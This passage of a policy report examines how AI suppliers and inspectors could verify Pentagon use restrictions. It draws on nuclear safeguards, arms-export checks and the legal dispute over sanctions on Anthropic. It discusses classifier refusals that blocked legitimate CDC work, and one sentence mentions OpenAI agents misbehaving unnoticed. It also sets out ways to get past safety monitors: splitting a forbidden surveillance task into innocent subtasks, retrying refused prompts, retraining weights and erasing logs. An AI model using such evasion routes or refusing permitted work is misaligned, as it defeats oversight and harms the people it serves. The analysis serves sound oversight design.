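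British judges rejected some of these promises. A review published by the UK Government described constant litigation over deportations that relied on them and several defeats for ministers, including one over assurances from Colonel Gaddafi's Libya.

The table puts the eleven factors as questions and applies them to Jordan's promise about torture and to OpenAI's agreement with the Department.

| Question | Jordan's assurances | OpenAI's agreement |
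|---|---|---|
| Can the judges read the terms? | Yes | Outsiders can read only selected passages |
| Are the terms specific? | Yes, quite detailed | Specific on commercial data, vague on weapons |
| Can the person who gave them bind the state? | Yes; they had approval at the highest level | Presumably for the Department, though the signatory is not public |
| Will local officials obey? | Probably; the case was famous | Uncertain; many users will never see the contract |
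| Does local law forbid the treatment? | Yes | Partly; the law permits much analysis of purchased data |
| Has the state joined the human rights convention? | No | The nearest equivalent is that the Department answers to US courts |
| Are relations strong, and has the state kept similar promises? | Long friendship, short record | Short relationship; record largely unknown |
| Can outsiders verify compliance? | Yes, through visits by a local human rights group | Partly, through OpenAI's cloud and staff |
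| Does the state investigate and punish abuse? | Poorly | It has inspectors and congressional committees, of uncertain strength |
| Has the state mistreated this person before? | Yes, by his account | The Army has kept files on protesters before |
| Have independent courts examined the assurance? | Yes, in detail | No |

The judges accepted Jordan's assurances even though some factors counted against them, because they weighed all the factors together. The terms were detailed, senior officials had a political stake in keeping them, and many people would be watching how Jordan treated one well-known prisoner. A supplier should therefore use the factors to guide its evidence gathering and should not simply count how many are favourable.

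Local law is the hardest factor to interpret. A promise may add little if the law already forbids the conduct, although officials who break it also risk punishment. If the law allows the conduct, the promise adds more but has less support from other institutions. OpenAI was reassured by the Department's view that mass domestic surveillance is illegal, but the March wording on commercial data seems to go further than the law and so depends almost entirely on the contract.

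The Department's record offers limited reassurance. It accepted restrictions from Anthropic but soon demanded their removal. There is no public finding that it broke them while they applied, but Anthropic had no way to see a breach. The older history is worse, since Senate investigators in the 1970s estimated that Army intelligence had kept files on about 100,000 Americans, many of them involved in lawful protest. As of 2026, the Army works under rules that resulted from that scandal, so the episode shows that the risk is real but not how likely it is now.

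Oversight inside the government can change too. In January 2025 the president dismissed the Department's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. A new inspector general still has legal powers to investigate, but may be slower to use them after seeing a predecessor dismissed.

OpenAI's best answer is that running the models in its own cloud would let it "independently verify" that the Department respects the limits. The European judges took similar reassurance about Jordan from a local monitoring group, although the group had little experience. The value of both arrangements depends on how much the monitors can see.

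The analogy with extradition is limited because violations are harder to detect when a government uses an AI model. Monitors in Jordan knew whom to visit and could ask him what had happened. A model may handle millions of requests, and the people whose records it searches do not know about the searches. An official can also describe a forbidden search in innocent terms, whereas a prisoner knows if an interrogator has beaten him.

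The legal standard also differs. European human rights law forbids torture absolutely, so judges must block a prisoner's transfer abroad if there is a real risk of it, whatever the benefits. A developer has no such rule and may accept a small risk for the sake of other benefits. The developer also makes that decision itself, with money at stake, while an independent court decides whether a prisoner can be transferred.

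States that exchange extradition promises deal with each other as equals, at least formally. If one breaks a promise, the other can refuse the next request. A company, however, depends on its government for permits, contracts and legal protection, so it may hesitate to complain even about a clear breach.

A supplier that keeps the model on its own servers, as OpenAI does, can in principle stop answering requests, whereas Sweden could not bring Agiza back once he was in an Egyptian prison. A developer that hands over a copy it cannot monitor or switch off, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, is much closer to Sweden's position. Such a developer has to judge the promise before delivery, because afterwards it can do little except protest and withhold the next version.

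## Checking that the limits are kept

A supplier can respond to a breach only if it learns of one, and what it can learn depends largely on who runs the model. The Department and its contractors run Claude Gov on their own systems. OpenAI agreed to supply its models only through the cloud, with a safety stack that it runs itself.

### What each developer can see

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see how officials use a delivered model and does not run or supervise the tests before the model enters service. The delivered model does not change on its own. In an April filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch".

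Anthropic stressed these facts to rebut the charge that it might sabotage Claude during a war, and the government eventually backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access. But the same facts mean that Anthropic has almost no way to check compliance with its own clause. It would have to hear about a breach from an official, a contractor or a journalist. Even asking questions is risky, since the Department treated one executive's question about an operation as a reason for distrust. A supplier in Anthropic's position needs a contractual right to ask questions and receive answers, for example in writing from a named official twice a year, so that nobody can treat a routine question as a hostile act.

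The Department could also let an inspector with a security clearance read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records, along with the highest-scoring prompts. That would give the supplier some reassurance without giving it any control over the model.

OpenAI has more ways than Anthropic to check that its limits are kept, because it can update its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers, and planned to keep cleared staff "in the loop". If officials found a new way to describe a forbidden task, OpenAI could in principle adjust a classifier within days, whereas Anthropic would have to train and deliver another model.

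How much OpenAI can verify depends on details it has not published. Being "in the loop" could mean reading suspicious requests as they arrive or giving advice when an officer asks for it. A classifier might block a request, alert OpenAI or only record it in a log that the Department controls. Secrecy may also keep a breach from the people who decide whether to end the contract, because an engineer who discovers one in a classified programme may commit a crime by describing it to an executive who lacks the right clearance. OpenAI may also have less freedom to update its classifiers than it did in February, because a presidential memorandum has since limited the changes a supplier can make without the government's consent.

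| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model? | The Department, its contractors and cloud providers | OpenAI, through the cloud |
| Who can see requests? | The Department | OpenAI's classifiers; its cleared staff, to an unknown extent |
| Can the developer stop a request? | Only through refusals it trained in before delivery | Probably, through its safety stack |
| Can it respond to new forms of misuse? | Only by supplying another model | Yes, by updating its classifiers |
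| What would it probably miss? | Any breach that nobody reports | Breaches that look like ordinary work or use another supplier's model |

A developer may not notice what happens even when it runs the model itself. OpenAI took months to learn of some of its own agents' misbehaviour, although no military secrecy rules kept its staff out.

Dario Amodei had a more basic objection to OpenAI's safeguards. In his leaked February message, he guessed that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military work, The Decoder reported. His technical reason was that a model lacks information about whether a human will review its answer and whether the records it processes belong to Americans or foreigners. A classifier that reads the same text lacks that information too.

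*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this problem with verifying a missile treaty. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement, because a permitted request and a forbidden one may be worded identically.

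The customer can supply some of the missing context. The contract could require each request involving personal records to state the source of the data and the legal authority for using it on a label. A request to attack a target could carry the electronic signature of the operator who approved it, and the safety stack could reject any attack request without one. Officials could still lie on a label or approve targets without reviewing them. But a false label leaves a record against a named person, and 50 approvals in a minute would show that nobody was reviewing the targets.

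### Splitting a task into innocent parts

An official who wanted to rank likely protesters would be foolish to ask for exactly that. Instead, the official could ask a model to do five small jobs:

1. Remove duplicate entries from a table of phone locations.
2. Mark which addresses are union halls or places of worship.
3. Count each phone's visits to the marked addresses.
4. Match the phone numbers to a list of names.
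5. Sort the names by the number of visits.

Each of the five parts is ordinary clerical work and harmless on its own, like the "scattered, individually innocuous data" that worried Anthropic. Suppose a classifier would catch the request 90 per cent of the time when made openly, but flags each part only 5 per cent of the time. If the flags are independent, it has about a 23 per cent chance of catching at least one part.

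Nuclear inspectors face an equivalent problem, which the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls "protracted diversion". This means taking nuclear material in small amounts that add up to enough for a bomb. Each removal may be too small to notice, so inspectors balance the material accounts over a longer period. An AI developer could likewise link all the requests that use the same dataset or belong to the same project, and judge them together.

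To link the requests, somebody has to store them for months. The Department could fairly object that the archive would show a foreign spy what its analysts were working on. Linking also fails if the official gives three of the jobs to Claude and two to Grok, or has a model write the ranking program and then runs that program elsewhere. No single developer would see the whole task, so a thorough check needs an inspector with access to all the Department's systems.

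### Refusals as enforcement

Refusal training can stop a forbidden request even when the developer cannot see it. The developer collects example requests, decides which ones the model should answer, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its responses match those decisions. The model then applies the pattern to new requests. This is necessary because nobody can list every forbidden request in advance, but it also leads models to refuse some legitimate work.

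The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The court did not describe the prompts, but a disease agency has to ask about dangerous germs, and so would someone who planned to spread them. The government's lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly as evidence against Anthropic. The judge found no evidence that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with how the company resolved the problem.

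The incident still supports one of the Department's concerns because, unlike the CDC, an officer in the middle of an operation cannot report refusals and wait for a remedy.

A more cautious model stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 requests are forbidden. A cautious model might refuse nine of them and 2 per cent of the legitimate requests, or about 2,000. A less cautious model might refuse six of the forbidden requests and 0.1 per cent of the legitimate ones, or about 100. The cautious model would therefore stop three more forbidden requests but refuse about 1,900 more legitimate ones. A classifier that flags requests instead of blocking them lets the officers keep working but gives reviewers thousands of false alarms to read.

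Refusals are also weak against a determined user who controls the model. If the model refuses a request 95 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the user has a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts. In a system like Claude Gov, the developer would not learn of the refused attempts. Someone who holds a model's weights may also be able to train it to stop refusing.

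### What nuclear inspectors try to detect

IAEA inspectors try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, rather than account for every gram. The IAEA sets that quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment first, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

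Inspectors also aim to detect missing nuclear material before a state could make it into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Plutonium in used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The shorter the time, the more often inspectors need to check. Geist (2017) explained to trainees at Los Alamos National Laboratory in *IAEA Sampling Plan* that inspectors aim for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. For less dangerous material, they accept 50 per cent, or 20 per cent when they are only verifying seals.

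An AI contract could set similar goals. The parties might want a 90 per cent chance of discovering ten forbidden searches in a month and design the checks accordingly. The time goal is harder to copy, because a model needs no conversion time. It can produce a list of protesters in an hour, but officials may take weeks to act on it, so a monthly check could still help. A drone strike, however, takes seconds. Later inspection can deter unlawful strikes and identify those responsible, but only a control that operates before the weapon fires can stop one.

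### How many records to read

Inspectors rarely have time to read everything, so they take a random sample. The number they need is approximately

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

where *N* is the number of records, *d* is the number of violations among them, and *b* is the chance of missing them all that the inspectors are willing to accept. The formula follows from a simple argument. If inspectors read a fraction *n*/*N* of the records, each violation escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. All *d* of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

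Geist applied the same reasoning to a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. A thief would need 15 assemblies to get 75 kilograms, so *N* is 100 and *d* is 15. For a 50 per cent chance of detection, *b* is 0.5, and inspectors need to measure only five assemblies, because finding one of the 15 dummies is enough to expose the theft.

Suppose that an agency has logged 1,000 sessions with a model, that ten of them broke the restriction, and that the inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing all ten. The approximate formula gives a sample of 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)), or about 206 sessions, and an exact calculation gives 205. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the formula never overestimates the sample size by more than three items in any case relevant to nuclear inspections.

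If there is only one violation, the inspectors have to read 900 sessions. They also have to recognise the violation, which is difficult if the official described the task in innocent terms. If they recognise only half of the violations they read, they need to read about twice as many sessions, so the 206 becomes about 411.

| Violations among 1,000 sessions | Sessions to read if reviewers recognise every violation | Sessions to read if they recognise half |
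|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | Impossible; reading all 1,000 gives a 50% chance |
| 2 | 684 | Impossible; reading all 1,000 gives a 75% chance |
| 5 | 369 | 738 |
| 10 | 206 | 411 |
| 50 | 45 | 90 |

Sampling is much better at detecting repeated violations than a single one. It therefore suits a ban on mass surveillance, if the surveillance takes many sessions, much better than a ban on autonomous killing, where a single forbidden strike matters. Similarly, the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) tells its inspectors that sampling can never prove a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than a specified level.

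A busy agency might have a million sessions rather than 1,000. To catch at least one of ten violations among them with the same confidence, inspectors would have to read about 206,000 sessions. At five minutes each, that would take about ten people a year. Nuclear inspectors reduce the work by dividing material into groups of similar items and sampling each group separately. Inspectors of AI use could do the same by grouping sessions that involved Americans' personal data. If 100 of the 1,000 sessions were in that group, including all ten violations, reading 21 of them would be enough. But somebody has to sort the sessions correctly, and an official who wanted to hide a search would try to keep it out of that group.

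All these figures assume that the logs are complete. If the agency had erased eight of the ten forbidden sessions, inspectors who read 206 of the remaining 992 would have only a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two left. If it had erased all ten, they would have no chance. The inspectors should also choose their sample only after the log is closed, because an official who knew which sessions they would read could keep forbidden uses out of those sessions.

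Nuclear inspectors test for gaps in a plant's accounts by comparing the material that should be there with the amount they measure. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". For AI, a cloud provider's meter could be used to check the log of requests in the same way. If the meter counted 1,040,000 requests and the log contains 1,000,000, someone has to explain the other 40,000. This works only if the agency cannot alter the meter, and it does not cover a second copy of the model running on another machine.

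The IAEA used to concentrate on checking the sites that states declared. In the early 1990s it discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in states that had agreed to full inspections, and from 1993 it set out to test whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In India, Israel and Pakistan it still inspects only particular items. It concluded that those items remained in peaceful use in 2024, Nuclear Engineering International reported. That conclusion does not cover the countries' other reactors, including Israel's at Dimona.

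### Norway's heavy water

Israel started that reactor with Norwegian heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on natural uranium while producing plutonium. Under a secret 1959 agreement, the company Noratom sold Israel the water for peaceful use. According to the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Memorandum of Conversation with Norwegian Foreign Ministry* (1959), the agreement gave Norway inspection rights and allowed it to end the sale if Israel broke the rules. The two governments could later agree to hand the checks over to the IAEA. Noratom avoided needing a Norwegian export licence by supplying water it had sold to Britain and then bought back.

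Norway hardly checked whether Israel kept its promises about the 20 tonnes of heavy water. It used its right to inspect only once, in 1961, when a former defence minister, Jens Christian Hauge, looked at the water during a private visit to Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post. The reactor did not start until 1963, so there was no plutonium for him to find. The Department's tests of a new Claude model have the same limitation, because they show how the model behaves before anyone has had a chance to misuse it.

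For the next 25 years, few people outside the two governments knew of Norway's right to inspect, so nobody could press Norway to use it. Norway began asking for inspections only after the sale became public in the 1980s and Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, had revealed details of Israel's nuclear work. JTA reported that Israel called the IAEA "unobjective" and said it was technically "impossible" to trace individual consignments because it had received several. By October 1987 Norway was insisting on its own right to inspect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

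The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, disputed Israel's technical excuse. It argued that the water's tritium and deuterium content would show whether Israel's records were right, and that most of the water would still exist because a reactor like Dimona loses only about 0.5 per cent a year. The group's *A Heavy Water Whitewash* added that Israel had admitted during the talks that it used the Norwegian water to start the reactor. In 1990 Israel agreed to sell about half of the water back to Norway. By then the reactor had been producing plutonium for decades, and Israel has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons.

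More inspections might not have been enough. American teams visited Dimona nine times between 1961 and 1969, and none learned of the secret underground plant there, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, had feared that they would discover it, but the hosts controlled what the visiting experts saw.

An AI supplier can avoid some of Norway's mistakes when it drafts the contract. The contract should state when inspections happen, so that they are routine and any skipped inspection has to be explained. At least some should take place after officials have begun to use the model. The inspection right should be public even if the results are secret. Norway also relied on Israel to distinguish Norwegian heavy water from water from other sources, so a supplier should insist that the logs identify which model handled each request.

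### Following weapons after delivery

The United States uses two programmes to check what happens to the weapons it exports. The State Department runs Blue Lantern, which covers sales by private companies. The Department of Defense runs Golden Sentry, which covers the government's own sales and transfers.

In fiscal 2025, the State Department began more than 390 Blue Lantern checks in 82 countries, up from 292 checks in 70 countries the year before, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It closed more than 350 cases, and 27 per cent were unfavourable. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 20 others, officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that a foreign company existed. The unfavourable share was 30 per cent in fiscal 2022 and more than a third in fiscal 2024.

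The rate of problems across all American arms exports is probably much lower than the one-quarter in these figures, because officials pick many cases that look suspicious, with help from a watch list of about 295,000 names. Choosing suspicious cases finds more problems per check, but only a random sample lets inspectors estimate how common violations are. Inspectors of AI use would need to do both.

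Some Blue Lantern checks also take place before the State Department grants a licence, so the department can still refuse the licence or remove a doubtful party from it. A developer that checks a government customer before delivery can likewise stop the sale, but it largely loses that ability after delivery.

Under Golden Sentry, American officials posted abroad monitor equipment by counting it. They make at least one routine check a quarter, often while visiting a base for some other reason. For more sensitive equipment, such as night vision devices and certain missiles, they also inspect the storage sites every year and check each item by serial number. One official told auditors that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and examined the missile if a seal was broken.

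The auditors came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) criticised much of what happened after officials noticed a problem. As of February 2025, the State Department's database listed 158 possible violations, but the department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019. It could not show that it had considered whether most of the others met the legal test for reporting. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had reached the department more than three years earlier. One concerned a military vehicle that had allegedly passed to a terrorist organisation, and the official responsible for the case could not remember it.

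GAO also examined 12 incidents in 12 countries. While those incidents were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the same countries. State could produce documents on its findings or actions for only two of the 12. In one of the two, a country might have used an American aircraft for an unauthorised purpose, but State decided there was no violation because the sale agreement had not clearly limited how the buyer could use the aircraft.

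Golden Sentry's greatest weakness as a model for AI is that its checks were not designed to discover whether a country used its weapons for a forbidden purpose, as GAO found in 2022. An inspector who checks serial numbers can tell whether a missile is still in its box or has been fired, but not what the target was. Use restrictions on AI are almost entirely about purpose, and an inspector who confirmed that every copy of Claude was on the right server would learn nothing about what officials had asked it.

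The people who make these checks also have reasons to overlook problems. They manage arms sales to the countries they inspect, and a defence official told GAO that some inspectors might not report badly stored night vision devices for fear of disrupting the relationship. GAO also listed "potentially conflicting duties" among the weaknesses of the Commerce Department's checks on exported firearms. OpenAI's engineers could face the same conflict, because they are supposed to both help the customer and monitor its use of the model.

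More effort does improve monitoring. In Ukraine, American inspectors could not reach many sites during the war and at first fell behind in tracking sensitive weapons. The Intercept (2025) reported a marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks. Part of the solution was to let Ukrainian forces count some equipment themselves and report the results, which is practical in a war but means relying on the customer's own reports.

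### Who could inspect classified use

Someone has to read the sessions, but most people who understand AI models are not allowed to see classified work. The United States has, or could have, four kinds of inspector.

| Inspector | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's cleared staff | They know how the model behaves | They depend on the customer for access, and their employer wants the sale |
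| The Department's inspector general | Legal power to demand records | The president can dismiss the inspector, and the secretary can stop some inquiries |
| Congressional committees | Control over money and legislation | Few staff and many other duties |
| An independent body | No stake in the sale or the operation | Someone has to create it, pay for it and give it access |

The supplier's staff would be the quickest to notice odd behaviour, such as a long series of requests about the same list of names. But if they are the only inspectors, the supplier can ignore what they report, and the Department can limit what they see because it chooses which rooms and systems they may enter.

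Inspectors general already work inside the classified system, where they review sensitive programmes and publish what they can, as the State Department Office of Inspector General did in a redacted report on the monitoring of aid to Ukraine. The Defense Department's inspector general has less freedom than most, because the law lets the secretary halt an inquiry to protect national security. Having to explain the decision to Congress afterwards is a useful safeguard against casual interference, but the official who might have ordered the misuse can still stop the investigation of it.

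Congressional committees have cleared staff and can hold up money for a programme that worries them. They could not read 206,000 sessions, and reading even 206 would be a poor use of their time. They are better placed to receive regular results from an inspector and ask why the numbers have changed. They can also send in GAO, whose work on arms exports shows how much auditors can learn by following a few cases closely.

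Independent bodies have inspected secret work in other fields. In Britain a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, leads a team that examines how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers and publishes an annual report. The closest American equivalent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has reviewed several classified programmes. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed three of its members.

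Reading search logs has exposed misuse before. Justice Department lawyers who reviewed the FBI's searches of a foreign intelligence database found that staff had looked up more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and people arrested during protests in 2020. In 2023, the government released a court opinion describing these searches. The reviewers worked for the same department as the FBI, so even an insider can find violations if the system records every search and the reviewer has the authority to read the records. But the lawyers discovered the searches after the FBI had made them, and the public learned of some of them about three years after they happened.

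The Department has good reason to worry about any of these arrangements, since each new reader could leak or be recruited as a spy. It could limit the risk by having the inspectors work on its premises, read only the sampled sessions and take no copies. The inspectors could tell the supplier only how many sessions they sampled, whether the log matched the meter, and whether they found a breach. The supplier could then decide whether to continue without learning anything about the operation.

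## When the agreement breaks down: withdrawal by the supplier and sanctions by the government

A supplier that learns of a breach needs a response that stops the forbidden use without causing more harm than the breach did. The government can also take measures against the supplier. In 2026 it took several against Anthropic, which had only refused new terms and had not accused the government of any breach.

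### Steps a supplier can take

A contract can set out the supplier's options in advance, from the mildest to the most severe, and end with a handover that limits the damage of a complete break:

1. **Query.** The supplier asks a named official what happened and gets a written answer within, say, ten days.
2. **Notice and time to correct.** The supplier states which clause it thinks the agency broke, and the agency has 30 days to stop and to delete the results.
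3. **Partial suspension.** The supplier cuts off the account or function involved and keeps everything else running.
4. **Termination.** The supplier ends the agreement.
5. **Orderly handover.** The supplier keeps the model running for a fixed period while the agency moves to another one.

Thirty days to fix a breach is reasonable when an inspection report is late, but far too long when an agency is ranking protesters, because the agency could produce a new list every day. The contract could therefore let the supplier suspend service immediately when a breach threatens people. Any suspension should be narrow enough that misuse by one military command does not cut off another that relies on the model to track incoming missiles.

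The supplier needs these rights in writing, because an ordinary federal contract requires it to keep working during a dispute. GSA's standard terms for commercial software also forbid a seller to suspend the government's rights unless the contract allows it. Courts sometimes excuse a supplier that stops work after a serious breach by the government, but a supplier that misjudges the breach is in default. If the agency then pays another company $70 million for work it had agreed to buy for $50 million, it can try to recover the $20 million difference from the supplier.

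Only a supplier that runs the model itself, as OpenAI does, can suspend part of the service. Anthropic could only withhold the next version of Claude Gov.

The length of the handover matters most to the customer. The Department took a little over seven months to replace Claude. On that schedule, 30 days' notice would have left it without a model for about six months, while six months' notice would have reduced the gap to about one month. But during a long handover, the supplier keeps serving a customer it no longer trusts. The supplier should at least keep the restrictions in force until the last day and have the right to leave sooner if the agency breaks them again.

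### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft suspended some of its services to Unit 8200, the Israeli military agency that intercepts communications. On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call had reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, largely in the Netherlands. The reports drew on leaked documents and interviews with people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. Some of the intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes.

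In May, Microsoft said that a first review of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August article, it commissioned a second review from an outside law firm. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records rather than the unit's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. These records showed that the defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and they supported parts of the article.

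On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith said the company applied that rule in every country. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity.

The unit still had the recordings when it lost the services seven weeks after the article. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and the paper's sources said it planned to store the data on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the suspension had not harmed the military's capabilities.

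Microsoft used billing records to confirm a suspicion without reading its customer's secret data, but the suspicion came from leaks. The suspension ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but could do little more, because an intelligence agency can copy recordings to another cloud in days. A developer with the best AI model would have more leverage, since replacing a model takes months.

### Starlink in Ukraine

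Ukraine had no good substitute for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX switched the service on in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukraine's army came to rely on it for directing artillery and flying drones, although under SpaceX's standard terms it was not intended for use in weapons.

In September 2022, Ukrainian forces wanted to use Starlink to steer explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. Starlink did not cover Crimea, and Musk refused an emergency request to extend it there. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had turned off existing coverage, but later corrected this. In 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September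 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, but its president, Gwynne Shotwell, had already confirmed in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

The cost of the service was also in dispute. In September 2022, SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost, which SpaceX estimated at almost $400 million for the next year. After the request became public, Musk said SpaceX would keep paying.

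On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had bought Starlink service for Ukraine. It did not publish the terms, but the New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work.

SpaceX still owned and ran the satellites, but the contract transferred the decision that had caused the most trouble, for some of the terminals. The parties to an AI contract could similarly agree in advance which uses are off limits and let the customer alone decide when and where to use the model for everything else. Musk's refusal over Crimea was especially disruptive because it came in the middle of an operation. If the two sides had agreed on the limit beforehand, Ukrainian commanders could at least have planned around it.

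### How the June memorandum answers the fear of withdrawal

Officials who remember Starlink have reason to fear any supplier that can withdraw, even one with good motives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) based the government's case on uncertainty. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objected when a "mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

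NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, addresses this fear with two rules. The technical rule bars suppliers from switching off or substantially altering a system in service without consent, and the commercial rule requires agencies to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their systems.

Anthropic's delivered models already met the technical rule because the company could not access them. The rule is more awkward for OpenAI, which runs its own safety stack and says it can update that stack. But the rule forbids only substantial changes that the government has not agreed to. Correcting a filter that blocks ordinary medical questions is probably too small a change to count. Adding a filter that blocks searches of location data would probably be substantial, so OpenAI would need the government's consent.

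The Department could give that consent in advance. The contract could let OpenAI update any filter that enforces an agreed restriction, on five days' notice, and require it to undo changes that block permitted work. Without such a clause, the Department could refuse each update, and users would have time to learn how to get around the old filters. The contract could also name the breaches that allow OpenAI to suspend an account.

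The commercial rule could be a greater threat. A filter that blocks a lawful request limits the government's use of the model, so if officials counted every such block as a violation, OpenAI would break the rule by enforcing its contract. The rule is more sensibly read as covering only limits the government has not accepted, but the officials who interpret it work for the government, which is OpenAI's customer. NSPM-11 does not by itself change the agreement OpenAI signed in February, but the Department can still ask for new terms at renewal or terminate the agreement.

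### The sanctions on Anthropic

The government sanctioned Anthropic through a presidential order to every federal agency, a ban on dealings with military contractors, and formal designations as a supply chain risk. In his order of 27 February, President Trump also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out, although Anthropic had already offered to help.

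Agencies began to comply within hours, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude that day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub[contractor]". The nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The Securities and Exchange Commission ordered staff to make Claude invisible on its internal site.

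Defense Secretary Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic had the widest reach. As written, it barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later admitted that no statute authorised the ban and did not try to defend it. But in March they had refused to agree to a court order against it, and Hegseth never withdrew it. The ban could be effective even if it was unlawful, because the Department could quietly stop giving contracts to companies that ignored it.

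More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures stayed in place, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

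### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), they covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days.

The designations rested on two statutes with similar purposes but different wording. According to Lawfare, Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, after foreign spies used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

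| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage the system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What can the agency do? | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | Exclude the supplier from covered information technology contracts and subcontracts |
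| Must it consider milder measures? | Yes | Yes |
| When must it notify the supplier? | The statute does not require notice beforehand, but the Constitution may | Before the decision, unless national security is urgent |
| Which court reviews the decision? | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| What happened to Anthropic's designation? | Judge Lin set it aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

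Because of the rule about courts, Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, which it did on 9 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said that it did not receive the determination signed on 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order, the contractor ban and the section 3252 designation. Five months later she ruled all three unlawful.

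She first found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin found much of the evidence of motive in the government's own documents. In a post on 27 February, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael wrote in his 2 March memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The private emails between Michael and Amodei, by contrast, were polite, and Michael still thought a deal was close even after the designation.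 Lin concluded that officials objected less to Anthropic's position in the talks than to its airing the dispute in public.

The government answered that a silent refusal would have led to the same designation. Lin found that the government's other arguments undercut this claim. In a separate filing, its lawyers had said the Department feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. By that reasoning, Anthropic would have faced the sanctions even if it had accepted all lawful uses on 27 February.

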